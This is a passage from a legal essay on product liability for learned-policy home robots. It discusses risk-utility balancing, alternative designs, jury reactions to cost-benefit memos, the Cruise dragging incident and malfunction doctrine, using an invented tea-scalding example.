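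The uncertainty also makes the choice of legal rule important. Suppose the maker estimated the lowest rate, left the precaution out, and learned from five years of accident reports that the middle rate was correct. On the usual reading of *Barker*, the jury would use the later figure and could find the design defective. Under section 2(b), the child's lawyers would have to show that the higher risk was foreseeable when the maker sold the robot.

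### One precaution, one task or the whole robot

In the calculation above, the benefit is what the owner would lose if the maker added one precaution. A maker would prefer to count the benefits of the whole robot, but that would excuse almost any fault in a useful product. If a buyer pays $20,000 for a machine that cleans, cooks and helps an elderly parent, $250 of expected harm looks trivial, even if a $1 part could have prevented all of it.

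Twerski and Henderson distinguish marginal analysis, which compares a product with a safer version of itself, from aggregative analysis, which compares the total risks of a whole category of products with its total usefulness. They say American courts have almost universally refused to declare whole categories defective. Removing the alcohol from whisky, for example, would make it safer but destroy its value to everyone who drinks responsibly. Courts leave bans on whole categories to legislatures. The Restatement's comments leave open an exception for very dangerous products of little use. In 2006, the Iowa Supreme Court rejected a plaintiff's argument that this exception applied to a trampoline.

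General-purpose robots blur this distinction. Making a machine that only serves tea refuse hot liquids would eliminate the product, but in a home robot the same refusal might be a software setting that removes one task out of hundreds, which looks more like an ordinary redesign. A New York appeals court dismissed a claim that ordinary cigarettes were defective because the companies could have sold light ones. Part of its reasoning was that smokers did not regard light cigarettes as a substitute. A home robot that refuses to carry tea would still be a substitute, for most purposes, for one that carries it. If courts accept this argument, a maker may have to justify each risky task separately, including tasks it never listed.

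Weighing precautions one at a time is also difficult, because a single precaution can affect every task. A robot carrying a kettle may be right to hold still near people, but the same precaution may be wrong when it is halfway through lifting someone out of a bath. Courts have faced similar trade-offs with cars. Tobriner cited a case in which moving a fuel tank might have prevented the plaintiff's injury but caused more injuries in other, more common accidents. In *Mikolajczyk*, a driver died after his seat gave way in a high-speed rear-end collision. Ford argued that a yielding seat protected more people overall, and the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a new trial so that a jury could weigh that argument.

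Suppose that holding still causes $120 of extra harm per robot in other tasks. Its net reduction in harm is then only $80, which is less than its $100 cost, so the test no longer requires it. A rule that the robot holds still only when carrying something hot might pass, but it depends on the learned policy recognising what is in the vessel.

A carmaker can list the main types of collision and estimate how often each occurs, but the maker of a general-purpose robot has no complete list of tasks over which to add up a precaution's costs and benefits. The robot maker can calculate them for the tasks it has tested and observed, but has to guess about the rest.

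### Benefits to owners and risks to bystanders

In the tea example, the owner enjoys most of the benefits of hot drinks, while the injured child may be a visitor. The Hand formula gives a dollar of the owner's convenience the same weight as a dollar of harm to the child. *Barker* expressly covers designs that are unsafe for bystanders.

The risk-utility test protects visitors better than the market would. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) expects informed buyers to pay for the safety they want, so that sellers supply it, but he adds that some risks, such as environmental hazards, have no market price. Risks to a buyer's guests are similar. If three-quarters of the scalds injured visitors, a selfish buyer would value having the robot hold still at only $50 and would refuse to pay $100 for it. The risk-utility test counts the full $200 benefit and so requires the precaution. It also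 avoids the problem with Wisconsin's *Horst* decision, which made a bystander's claim depend on how much danger an ordinary buyer would expect.

But the same arithmetic lets an owner's convenience outweigh a child's burns. The robot is allowed to carry hot liquids because owners value that at $600 and the expected injuries come to $250, although the injured children get none of the benefit. If the robot holds still and a child is scalded anyway, the child's design claim fails because the robot was reasonably safe. With 100,000 such robots in use, about two children a year would be in that position.

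### Keating's criticism of the Third Restatement

In *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, Keating objects to results like leaving those two children without compensation. He sees section 402A of the Second Restatement as a form of enterprise liability, under which a business pays for the accidents characteristic of its activity, whether or not it was at fault, and spreads the cost among everyone who benefits from the product. Under negligence, the cost of a reasonable risk stays with whoever happens to be hurt.

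Keating accepts that *Barker* stopped short of enterprise liability, since jurors still weigh risks and benefits. But it was stricter than negligence because it offered plaintiffs two routes to recovery, shifted the burden of proof to the maker and allowed hindsight. The Third Restatement reversed all three choices for design defects. Keating mainly objects that it did so while claiming only to summarise existing law when courts were deeply divided, which he calls "a kind of bad faith".

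Keating relies partly on a survey that Frank Vandall published in 1995, while the Restatement was still in draft. Vandall found that most jurisdictions did not use risk-utility balancing as their only test and did not require an alternative design. They were evenly split over whether to judge a maker by what was known at the time of sale or at the time of trial. Keating also notes that when the Nevada Supreme Court reviewed the question in 2017, it cited only eight states that used risk-utility as their exclusive test.

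Twerski and Henderson reply that courts had applied a fault-based standard to designs for thirty years while calling it strict liability. Others had noticed this well before the Third Restatement. *Unmasking the Test for Design Defect* (Birnbaum, 1980) traced the law's path from negligence through warranty and strict liability back to negligence.

The drafters cite case outcomes as evidence. Missouri's Supreme Court has rejected the consumer expectations test, risk-utility balancing and the alternative design requirement as jury instructions. Yet courts applying Missouri law have repeatedly dismissed claims that lacked a credible alternative design and let claims that had one proceed. Connecticut's highest court rejected the requirement in 1997, but Twerski and Henderson found no reported case there in which a plaintiff had reached a jury without an alternative design, except where the product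 simply malfunctioned.

Twerski (2020), in *An Essay on the Quieting of Products Liability Law*, extended the search to the 17 states that allow recovery based on consumer expectations. In 15 of them, he found no case in which the plaintiff had failed to offer an alternative design. His *A Quarter Century After the Products Liability Restatement* (2025) concludes that most jurisdictions have adopted the alternative-design requirement.

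They also argue that a product can fail a risk-utility test only if the maker should have designed it more safely or nobody should have sold that kind of product at all. Since courts refuse to condemn whole categories of products, the plaintiff must be relying on a safer design. They consider full enterprise liability unworkable because almost any product can be called a cause of almost any accident, and because users who were sure of compensation would take less care.

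The two sides partly counted different things. Vandall and the Nevada court counted the rules that courts had announced, while Twerski and Henderson looked mainly at what successful plaintiffs had proved. Plaintiffs may offer an alternative design because it persuades jurors, even where no rule requires it, so the practice does not show that the requirement is law everywhere. Twerski and Henderson are also defending a rule they drafted. They admit that they left the word "negligence" out of it because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability, and that they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability". These admissions give some support to Keating's complaint about candour.

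For a robot maker, the drafters' evidence is still the better guide to what will happen at trial. In nearly every serious design case, an expert will describe a safer robot, which the maker should already have considered.

Keating's preferred rule might not change the design. A maker that had to pay for every scald would still spend $100 to avoid $200 of harm, and would not give up $600 of usefulness to avoid $250 of harm. But the maker would have to compensate the people who were still scalded. It would also have a reason to look for precautions that plaintiffs' experts are unlikely to think of, which could matter a good deal with learned behaviour that outsiders cannot easily study.

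### Writing the calculation down

The law seems to call for a careful company to make a calculation like the one for the tea robot, but in practice that calculation can become the plaintiff's strongest evidence. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, against General Motors after a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu severely burned its occupants. Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's own analysis of fire risks and the costs of changing the design.

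Another jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan whose rear door had opened in a crash. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 in tooling plus 50 cents a vehicle. Viscusi argues that jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with one child's death, when they should compare it with the small chance of a death in each vehicle. These figures are the juries' awards, not the amounts the companies finally paid.

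Viscusi tested this explanation on almost 500 people who were eligible for jury service. They read about car accidents in which the company had decided against a safety improvement, either with or without first analysing its risks and costs. Respondents were more likely to award punitive damages when the company had done the analysis, even if it had used the methods of government regulators. In principle, a sound analysis showing that the improvement was not worth its cost should have protected the company from these damages. When the company had placed a higher value on safety in its analysis, respondents treated that value as a starting point and awarded larger sums.

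These were survey answers, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate together. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the result unsurprising after public anger at Ford, which had rejected an $11 safety change to the Pinto on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticised related research by Viscusi and Reid Hastie as a weak basis for changing the jury system. Judges may be less of a problem for companies. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than the mock jurors and were less inclined to demand zero risk.

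Companies may have responded by no longer doing the analysis. Viscusi (2015) writes in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that all the major American carmakers carried out detailed studies of safety and cost in the 1970s and 1980s, and that they stopped partly because of large verdicts. In 2014, General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch that had caused 13 documented deaths. The company's 315-page investigation report mentioned no safety studies of the switch or of any other part. Viscusi infers from this history that the earlier verdicts contributed to the absence of studies, but other failings at General Motors could explain why the report mentioned none.

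He also faults the old studies for setting the value of a life too low. Carmakers had used the sums that courts award to bereaved families, which mainly replace lost income. Regulators instead use the value of a statistical life, derived from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. If workers accept $910 a year for an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death, 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation was using that figure in 2015, and such values are roughly ten times a worker's lost earnings. A robot maker that used court awards for L could therefore reject precautions it should take. But if real jurors behave like Viscusi's respondents, they could penalize a company more for using the higher figure. He proposed legal protection for companies' risk analyses to remove this dilemma.

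Without such protection, a robot maker takes a risk whether or not it puts its analysis in writing. A memo on the tea robot would show that the company expected some children to be scalded and kept the feature because owners valued it at $600. Having no memo may be worse, particularly in California, where the maker must prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks. It would then have to rely on calculations made after the accident, and the child's lawyers could also cite the lack of any analysis as evidence of negligence.

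In later experiments reported in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi found that mock jurors still punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards varied with how the analysis was presented at trial. A manufacturer might do better to compare injuries with other injuries, rather than with cost, where it can. For instance, it could record how many falls a robot would cause if it froze while helping someone out of a bath. That would not help it defend letting the robot carry hot liquids at all, because the main benefit there is the owner's convenience.

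## What counts as a safer alternative design for a trained robot

In most serious design cases, the plaintiff will need to describe a safer version of the robot. An expert who says that a lawnmower should have had a guard can build one and fit it. A trained robot is harder to correct because much of its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that nobody chose individually. The difficulty depends on which part of the robot the plaintiff wants to change.

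### The parts of a robot's design

Limits built into the hardware are the easiest for a court to assess. A weaker motor or a slip clutch caps how hard an arm can push, whatever the learned policy commands. If a robot cracks a man's rib while lifting him out of a bath, his lawyers would have to show that a lower cap was available when the maker sold the robot, that it would have prevented the injury, and that the robot could still do its work. An engineer can measure all of this on a test rig. The claim might fail on the last point, because a grip too weak to crack a rib may also be too weak to hold a wet adult.

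A separate safety controller is nearly as easy to assess because it is a conventional program. The plaintiff's expert can read it, add a rule and run the changed version on an identical robot. In the bath case, the rule might loosen the grip when the measured force exceeds a set limit. The expert must also show that the controller could have detected the danger, which would be difficult in the tea case. A controller could slow the robot near everyone, but the maker would then produce evidence of how much that interferes with other tasks.

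The maker could also program the robot to refuse some tasks, or to ask the owner before starting them. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, treat such choices as evidence of how careful a developer was. In their hypothetical case, a company lets an AI agent launch other agents without the user's approval, although it could feasibly have required approval for each step. A home robot could ask whether to carry the kettle while a toddler is in the kitchen. The scalded child's lawyers would have to show that the robot would have recognised the situation and asked, and that the parent would then have said no or picked the child up. They would also have to consider how often the robot would ask, because an owner who gets forty questions a day will soon approve them without thinking.

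Developers often give a model a system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that apply to every request. Ramakrishnan accepts that these instructions are plausibly part of a model's design. His example is a chatbot that is told to put great weight on pleasing the user and then confirms a user's psychotic delusions. A robot that takes spoken commands might have an instruction to finish tasks quickly. Rewording that instruction costs almost nothing, so the plaintiff could easily prove that the change was feasible. Proving that the new wording would have worked is harder because models do not follow instructions reliably. An expert would have to run the kitchen scene many times with each wording and count the spills.

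Training data and objectives are harder still. The objective is the score that engineers train the policy to raise. Jurors could readily understand a complaint that the maker rewarded fast deliveries and set no penalty for passing close to children. According to *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024), developers exercise most of their discretion early, when they choose the learning algorithm, its settings and some of the data, though they often reuse other people's choices. The child's lawyers might discover that the maker had recorded thousands of demonstrations of carrying drinks, none with a toddler in the room. They would still need to show that a policy trained on better data would have been safer, and no expert can establish that by inspecting the data.

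The amount of testing fits the idea of a design least well, because a test alone doesn't change the robot. The plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable maker would have run the missing test, that it would have revealed the danger, and that the maker would then have changed the robot or delayed its release. Courts do recognise a duty to test. Sharkey quotes a ruling that a manufacturer must test its product adequately to help determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and notes that courts have imposed testing duties on makers of drugs and medical devices. But this duty must have limits. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) points out that nobody can create a model that handles every unusual case perfectly, and that product liability involves weighing the cost of further testing against the harm.

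### Whether anyone designs the weights

Claims about inadequate testing are central to Ramakrishnan's doubts about treating AI models as products. He writes about large AI models, but engineers train a robot's policy in much the same way.

He begins with the main stage of training, an automated process of trial and error that sets the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). The weights are therefore "discovered rather than designed", so a model can have a dangerous tendency that nobody chose and that its system prompt does not encourage. If that tendency injures someone, the victim's real complaint may be that the developer released the model without testing it enough.

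Ramakrishnan then compares the jury instructions. California's standard risk-benefit instruction, No. 1204, lists the five *Barker* factors, three of which concern an alternative design. In a case about poor testing, he argues, this instruction would either confuse jurors or refer to the tests only indirectly. California's negligence instruction is more direct, because jurors must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the developer's situation. He concludes that negligence would better focus jurors on what went wrong.

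Plaintiffs in many states can bring both claims, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this fully solves the problem. The jury hears the same evidence for both, and courts often bar it from reaching different verdicts on them. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that the company could not have been negligent in designing its Blazer if the design was not defective. A jury that found no better design for a robot might therefore feel unable to blame the maker for poor testing.

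He also describes injuries that no change to the model would have prevented. A developer may need employees to watch how people use its model, and those employees may miss something. Similarly, if staff reviewing near-miss reports at a robot company ignored ten about robots brushing past toddlers while carrying hot drinks, the failure would be in the company's conduct after the sale.

Choi makes a related objection, that lawyers who treat an AI system as a product, like those who would treat it as a person, see it as a self-contained object and play down the human work behind it. This shortcut works when the cause of an injury is easy to understand, but it is less helpful when the cause is complex. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) likewise argues that most approaches to AI safety divert attention from the people who design, test and maintain these systems. Choi nevertheless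 favours strict liability rather than negligence for the near term, partly because society does not yet depend on AI. Later, where experts disagree and developers must use their judgment, he would have courts apply the customs of the profession, as they do with doctors.

Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, replies to Choi that product liability allows plenty of evidence about human work. Manufacturing defects often result from human errors in production, and a plaintiff with a product claim could cite how the developer chose settings, cleaned the data and ran tests. She also quotes Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, who prefer judging the product because judging a company's practices tends to reward convention. She cites Jim Dempsey for the opposing view that software developers need a clear standard of care and that judges would be too slow to supply one.

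Ramakrishnan concedes that Sharkey's point is "true enough" but maintains that a product claim will sometimes distort the significance of these choices. So they agree on much of the evidence but disagree about how jurors will use it. Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors the same facts with one instruction or the other.

"Discovered rather than designed" is accurate for individual weights but understates the maker's control. The maker decides what the training rewards, which examples to use and which of the resulting policies to sell. A home robot also has motors, sensors and a safety controller that engineers design in the ordinary way, so fewer robot cases should depend on testing alone. Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest when all of those parts were sensible and the policy still did something dangerous that an obvious test would have revealed. In that situation, negligence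 also gives the maker a clearer requirement to run the test.

Choi gives some reason to think such tests are informative. A neural network is a continuous function, so its results on a sample of inputs are evidence of how it will respond to similar ones, whereas conventional software can fail at any point in the program. But he warns that models often perform worse in use than in tests because the test data poorly represented the real world. A robot's small error early in a task can also grow into a large one, because each movement changes what its cameras record next.

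### Retraining and its side effects

The child's lawyers might argue that the maker should have trained the policy further on recordings of people carrying kettles around toddlers. But the same weights control every task, so training that keeps kettles away from toddlers may also change how the robot lifts a laundry basket or steadies someone on the stairs. Choi quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on a similar trade-off, in which a model that developers optimise to withstand deliberate attacks may become less accurate.

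An engineer can often predict the side effects of adding a guard to a lawnmower from a drawing, but learning the side effects of retraining a robot requires retraining it and testing the new policy on many tasks. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a second attempt with the same data would produce a somewhat different policy. An expert who proposes only "a retrained robot" as the safer alternative therefore has not yet identified a particular design.

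The invented figures for the tea robot show why this matters. Its expected scald harm was $250 per robot. Suppose that retraining would remove $150 of this and cost $50. An expert who tested only the carrying of kettles would conclude that the maker should have done it. But suppose that the retrained robot also drops more objects and bumps into more people, which adds $120 of harm. The net reduction is then

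$150 − $120 = $30,

which is less than the $50 cost, so the risk-utility test does not require the retraining. If the added harm were $90 instead, the net reduction would be $60 and the test would require it.

The outcome therefore depends on a figure that neither side can measure completely, because owners can give the robot tasks that nobody has tested. Gaps in this evidence would weaken the maker's case in California, where the maker has to justify its design, but would weaken the child's case in Texas.

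A plaintiff has a better chance if the alternative design they propose is a policy that already exists. The maker will have trained many versions before choosing one, and it may have released others since. If a rejected version carried hot liquids more safely and did everything else about as well, an expert could run it and the chosen version and compare them. If there is no such version, the plaintiff would do better to propose a change outside the policy, such as a kettle with a locking lid, because its side effects are easier to trace.

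### Fleet records and competing products

In 2017, Mark Geistfeld, now a reporter for the American Law Institute's AI project, suggested a way to judge automated cars without studying how their software reaches decisions. He reasoned that the same operating system drives every car in a fleet, so the fleet's record shows how well that system performs. As Choi summarises the proposal, the maker would not be liable if its cars were at least twice as safe as human drivers. Geistfeld meant this as a standard for the design of a properly functioning car, and makers would still be liable for malfunctions and missing warnings.

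Ramakrishnan also thinks courts can use such records. In ordinary car cases, they already consider a product line's overall fatality rate and the manufacturer's policies and release decisions. Courts do not need to explain what happened inside a neural network, just as they do not need neuroscience to decide whether a human driver was careless.

Geistfeld's standard would give a maker a number to meet before anyone is hurt, which tort law rarely does. But it would be difficult to apply to home robots, because there is no human accident rate to halve. Hospitals can count the toddlers scalded by tea, but nobody records how many cups parents carry past them. A single average for all tasks could also hide a robot's poor safety record with kettles if it handled laundry very safely.

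Serious injuries may also be too rare for a fleet record to show which policy is safer. Suppose that 100,000 robots use the original policy for a year and another 100,000 use the retrained one. At the invented rates, the first group would cause about ten scalds and the second about four. But if the policies were equally safe and each group were expected to cause seven scalds, the retrained group would still cause at least six fewer scalds than the other about 7 per cent of the time, by chance. Makers and experts would also have to rely on staged tests and records of near misses.

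A robot with a good average safety record can still be defective, as a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its car braked hard but still hit the pedestrian, who was low on the ground. The software wrongly classified this as a side collision, so the car pulled over out of traffic with the pedestrian underneath. Mukherjee and Chang, citing California's motor vehicle department, report that the car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

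Pulling over is often the safer response to a crash, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The plaintiff's alternative design would keep the car stopped when someone might be under it. After three weeks of reviewing driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that rare would barely affect a fleet's overall crash rate, but it might still be a design defect if the correction was cheap.

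Mukherjee and Chang argue that it was one by comparing Cruise with its competitors. They say Waymo and Mobileye had published designs in which the car comes to a safe stop after a collision. A competitor's working product is useful evidence because it shows that an alternative is feasible. But these two examples are weaker than Mukherjee and Chang suggest. The Mobileye document dates from 2024, after the accident, and the sentence they quote from it concerns system failures rather than collisions. The Waymo guide is dated October 2023, the month of the accident.

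Cruise's own correction is more persuasive. It recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. But federal courts generally do not allow a later repair as proof that the original design was defective, though they may admit it if the maker disputes that the repair was feasible. California's courts are more permissive in strict liability cases. Product liability also generally covers only products that a company sells or distributes. Cruise had never sold its cars, so the pedestrian might have had to rely on negligence.

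Comparisons between home robots will be harder because the machines differ. Weave's Isaac 1 has no fingers, so its record with laundry is little evidence of how safely a humanoid could carry a kettle. Comparisons would work better for behavior that all robots need, such as how they respond after hitting someone. A maker also cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Hand held that a whole industry's failure to adopt an available safety device does not excuse the defendant.

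### Whether the change would have prevented the injury

A plaintiff who identifies something the maker should have done must also show that the omission caused the injury. In the Cruise case, staying put would have prevented the dragging but not the two impacts before it. Causation can be hard to prove when a robot's behaviour is learned. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) lists opacity and unpredictability among the features of AI systems that may make it harder for victims to prove a defect and its causal link to the harm.

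Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose argument Ramakrishnan discusses, is especially concerned about testing. If a developer carelessly skips some safety tests and its model later injures someone, the victim must show that the tests would have led the developer to withhold the model or add a safeguard, and that this would have prevented the injury. Weil expects many victims to fail because nobody can trace the harmful output through the model, so he would make developers strictly liable.

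Ramakrishnan answers that courts have often relaxed the requirement to prove causation when the ordinary rule would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. When a company gives no warning, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed too high a dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not turn back to search for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court held the shipowner fully liable.

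This answer is convincing when the missing test closely matches the accident. For example, a maker that never tested its robot around toddlers and hot drinks was careless because a toddler might be scalded. The answer is less convincing when the maker ran a broad set of tests and the plaintiff says only that it should have run more.

Statistics can help, but only up to a point. In a civil case, the plaintiff must usually show that the alternative would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If R₀ is the rate of scalds with the original policy and R₁ the rate with a safer one, the share of the original scalds that the safer policy would have prevented is at least

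(R₀ − R₁) ÷ R₀.

If the original policy causes ten scalds and the retrained one causes four, retraining would have prevented 60 per cent of the scalds, which is enough under the ordinary rule. Suppose another precaution costs $20 and prevents 40 per cent of scalds, or $100 of harm per robot. The risk-utility test clearly requires it. But if that percentage were the only evidence, there would be only a 40 per cent chance that the precaution would have prevented any given child's injury. A court that applied the ordinary rule strictly would reject every claim, and the maker would pay nothing for leaving the precaution out. Calabresi's approach would allow those claims to reach a jury.

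California's instruction No. 1204 also reduces the problem, because the plaintiff has to prove only that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The burden of proof then shifts to the maker, as in *Barker*. A child scalded because of the path the policy chose could probably meet that requirement without proving how a policy trained on different data would have behaved.

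Robots can also produce better evidence than most products. If the maker keeps the sensor data and the exact version of the policy, experts can reconstruct the accident in simulation and run it repeatedly with and without the proposed change. They need a simulation because if the robot moved differently, its camera images would differ from the recorded ones.

A maker that keeps no such records might not benefit from their absence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan cites, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court required the hotel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a company that chose not to save its robot's camera footage.

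## Malfunctions and departures from intended design

A plaintiff who alleges a manufacturing defect does not have to show that a safer design was possible, because the product is judged against the maker's own design. Section 2(a) of the Third Restatement applies "even though all possible care was exercised", so a bottler is liable for a cracked bottle even if no inspection could have found the crack. Casey notes in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) that manufacturing defect claims are rare.

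### Robots that differ from the released version

A robot's software, like its hardware, can have a manufacturing defect. An update might fail halfway and leave one robot with parts of two control policies, or a faulty memory chip might change some of the weights. That robot differs from the version its maker tested and released, and the maker is liable for any injury that results.

This gives engineers a clear requirement. Whenever the robot starts, it can calculate a checksum for its software files and stay still unless the result matches the released version's. A checksum is a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of a file changes. The robot can also check its sensors against known measurements. These checks help keep every robot the same as the ones the maker tested, but they don't make the tested behaviour safe.

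Ramakrishnan thinks that a model's malfunctions are probably not manufacturing defects, which courts generally understand as flaws in how a particular item was built, rather than in a whole product line. A mistake in training might be an exception. Suppose the engineers planned to penalise the policy during training for passing close to a child, but a typing error set the penalty to zero. Every robot would share a flaw that departs from the maker's plan, as when one contaminated ingredient spoils a batch of food. If a robot injured a child, the training plan would be the child's best evidence of this departure. If the engineers applied the penalty as planned and the policy still passed too close, the child would probably have to prove a design defect.

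### Section 3 and the malfunction doctrine

Sometimes nobody can tell what was wrong with a product, for example because it burned. The malfunction doctrine, in Section 3 of the Third Restatement, lets a jury infer a defect without proof of the specific fault if the accident was "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product ..." and causes that arose after the sale, such as wear or misuse, do not fully explain it. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021), courts that accept the doctrine reason that products do not ordinarily malfunction unless they are defective.

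In *Allstate v. Hamilton Beach* (2007), an insurer blamed a fire on a new coffee maker that its owner had used only once. A federal appeals court let a jury decide whether the power cord was defective, although nobody had identified a specific defect in it.

The inference weakens as a product ages, because owners and repairers have had more time to damage it. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this reasoning to a fan installed more than ten years before a fire. Ohio's Supreme Court rejected a claim over a car only four months old because a major electrical repair was equally likely to have caused the fault. States also differ on the rule itself. In *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway*, a 2004 Texas Supreme Court case, Hecht wrote that Texas allows circumstantial proof of a defect in certain cases but that section 3 does not accurately restate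 its law.

The Third Circuit's *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026) matters more for robots because the product survived the accident. Millentine Coates was driving a 2002 Ford Explorer in the U.S. Virgin Islands in 2016 when, by her account, the airbags inflated for no reason and she crashed into a hillside. The airbag control module had recorded neither the inflation nor the crash. Her expert found old fault codes in the module that he thought were suspicious and proposed taking it apart, but nobody did. Coates argued that the missing data was equivalent to the destruction of the product.

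The judges disagreed, holding that she could not use the malfunction doctrine because the car and the module were still available for inspection. They added that her evidence would have been too weak anyway, since the car was 14 years old and had gone through three owners and several repairs. Other courts have allowed the doctrine when the product survived, though typically with little discussion of whether it should apply.

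A home robot will usually survive an accident with a toddler, so under *Coates* the child's lawyers would have to examine it and try to prove a specific defect. For a learned policy, that means running it in many staged kitchens, because nobody can find the fault by reading the weights. The lawyers could argue that an unreadable file is as useless to them as one destroyed by fire, but Coates lost with a similar argument. The robot's age might matter less than a car's, because a four-year-old robot could be running week-old software, and a maker that sends out a new policy every month has arguably distributed a new product each time.

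It may be harder to show that the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. If a robot's arm strikes a guest sitting on the sofa, the accident clearly qualifies. But careful people also spill tea, so a spill alone is weak evidence that a robot was defective.

Human operators complicate these claims further. In *A Broken Theory*, Beglinger describes a patient who suffered lasting injuries after an operation with the da Vinci surgical robot and sued its maker under the malfunction doctrine. The plaintiff in such a case must offer evidence ruling out abnormal use and other reasonable causes, which is difficult when a surgeon was operating the robot. Beglinger argues that surgical robotics needs a new doctrine. An accident while a remote operator was controlling 1X's NEO would raise the same problem.

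### Geistfeld's perfection tax

In July 2026, Mark Geistfeld argued that the Third Restatement's definition of a malfunction, as a departure from what the maker manifestly intended, does not suit AI. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. If it does so and a passenger is still hurt, it has not departed from the maker's intent. AI developers tend to state their safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash". Every crash would then be a departure from intent and make the developer strictly liable, even if the system was carefully designed and the crash was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises developers for safety measures that reduce harm without eliminating it.

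On this reading, every collision between a home robot and a person would be a malfunction, since no maker intends its robot to hit people. The result would be close to across-the-board strict liability. Zachary Henderson's *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes such liability, partly because AI products vary so much in risk, and gives a treadmill and a demolition robot as examples.

Courts may not go that far. Section 2(a) refers to an intended design, and a judge could hold that "do not hit people" is a goal rather than a design. Carmakers intend their cars not to crash, yet courts do not treat every crash as a manufacturing defect. Geistfeld's argument is stronger for section 3, which one Virgin Islands court described as covering products that fail to perform their "manifestly intended function". Even under section 3, a jury may infer a defect but does not have to.

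Geistfeld proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A of the Second Restatement. In his account, the section rests on a tort warranty, an implied assurance of safe performance. The warranty protects people who had no contract with the seller, and the seller cannot disclaim it. Jurors would decide whether the robot performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning of its inherent dangers. Consumers given such a warning do not expect perfection, so an injury alone would not prove a malfunction.

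This would remove the perfection tax, but the result would depend heavily on the warning, and people still have few settled expectations about robots. A warning that the robot "may occasionally spill liquids" could mean one spill in a hundred trips or one in a million. Courts would have to decide how precise an adequate warning must be. Some courts may already count disclosure of a danger in the maker's favor. Faegre Drinker reports a case in which the court rejected the malfunction doctrine because the alleged failure was a known risk of the product.

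### Published safety rules and random variation

Suppose two makers sell robots that are equally likely to scald someone. Maker A has published a rule that its robot must never spill hot liquid on a person, and Maker B has published nothing. If courts judge a maker's intent only by what it has stated, A is liable for every scald and B may escape liability, so A's lawyers would advise it to delete the rule. If courts assume both makers meant to avoid scalds, both are liable every time and B gains nothing by publishing nothing. Under Geistfeld's warranty, the makers would have the same liability unless A's rule had led buyers to expect a safer robot, as advertising can.

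Maker A could also rewrite its rule as a safety specification with a tolerated rate of failure, such as one spill per 1,000 staged approaches by a child-sized dummy. A single spill would then be consistent with the intended design. The child's lawyers could still prove a departure by testing the policy. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, four or more spills in 1,000 trials would happen only about 2 per cent of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the robot failed its specification. The new rule would be less appealing in an advertisement, but engineers could test it and courts could apply it without demanding perfection.

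Random variation makes it harder to say what the intended design is. Many learned policies start each calculation from random numbers, so the same robot can move slightly differently in the same situation. It might carry a kettle safely 9,999 times and tip it on the next trip, with no change to its weights or hardware. On the usual definition of a manufacturing defect, someone scalded by the kettle would have to show that the design was defective, because the engineers designed the policy to produce a range of movements and the tip came from that range. A bottler, by contrast, is strictly liable for one cracked bottle in a large batch because that bottle departs from its design.

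The child's claim seems no weaker than that of someone hurt by the bottle. Both injuries are rare results of a process that the company controls and the victim cannot examine, and this difficulty of proof was an early reason for making manufacturers strictly liable. Ramakrishnan accepts that the same reason might justify some form of strict liability when a model clearly malfunctions. Under Geistfeld's warranty, the source of the variation would not matter, because jurors would consider only how dangerously the robot performed. Engineers should still record the random numbers, because nobody can reproduce the movement exactly without them.

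### Malfunctions as evidence of negligence

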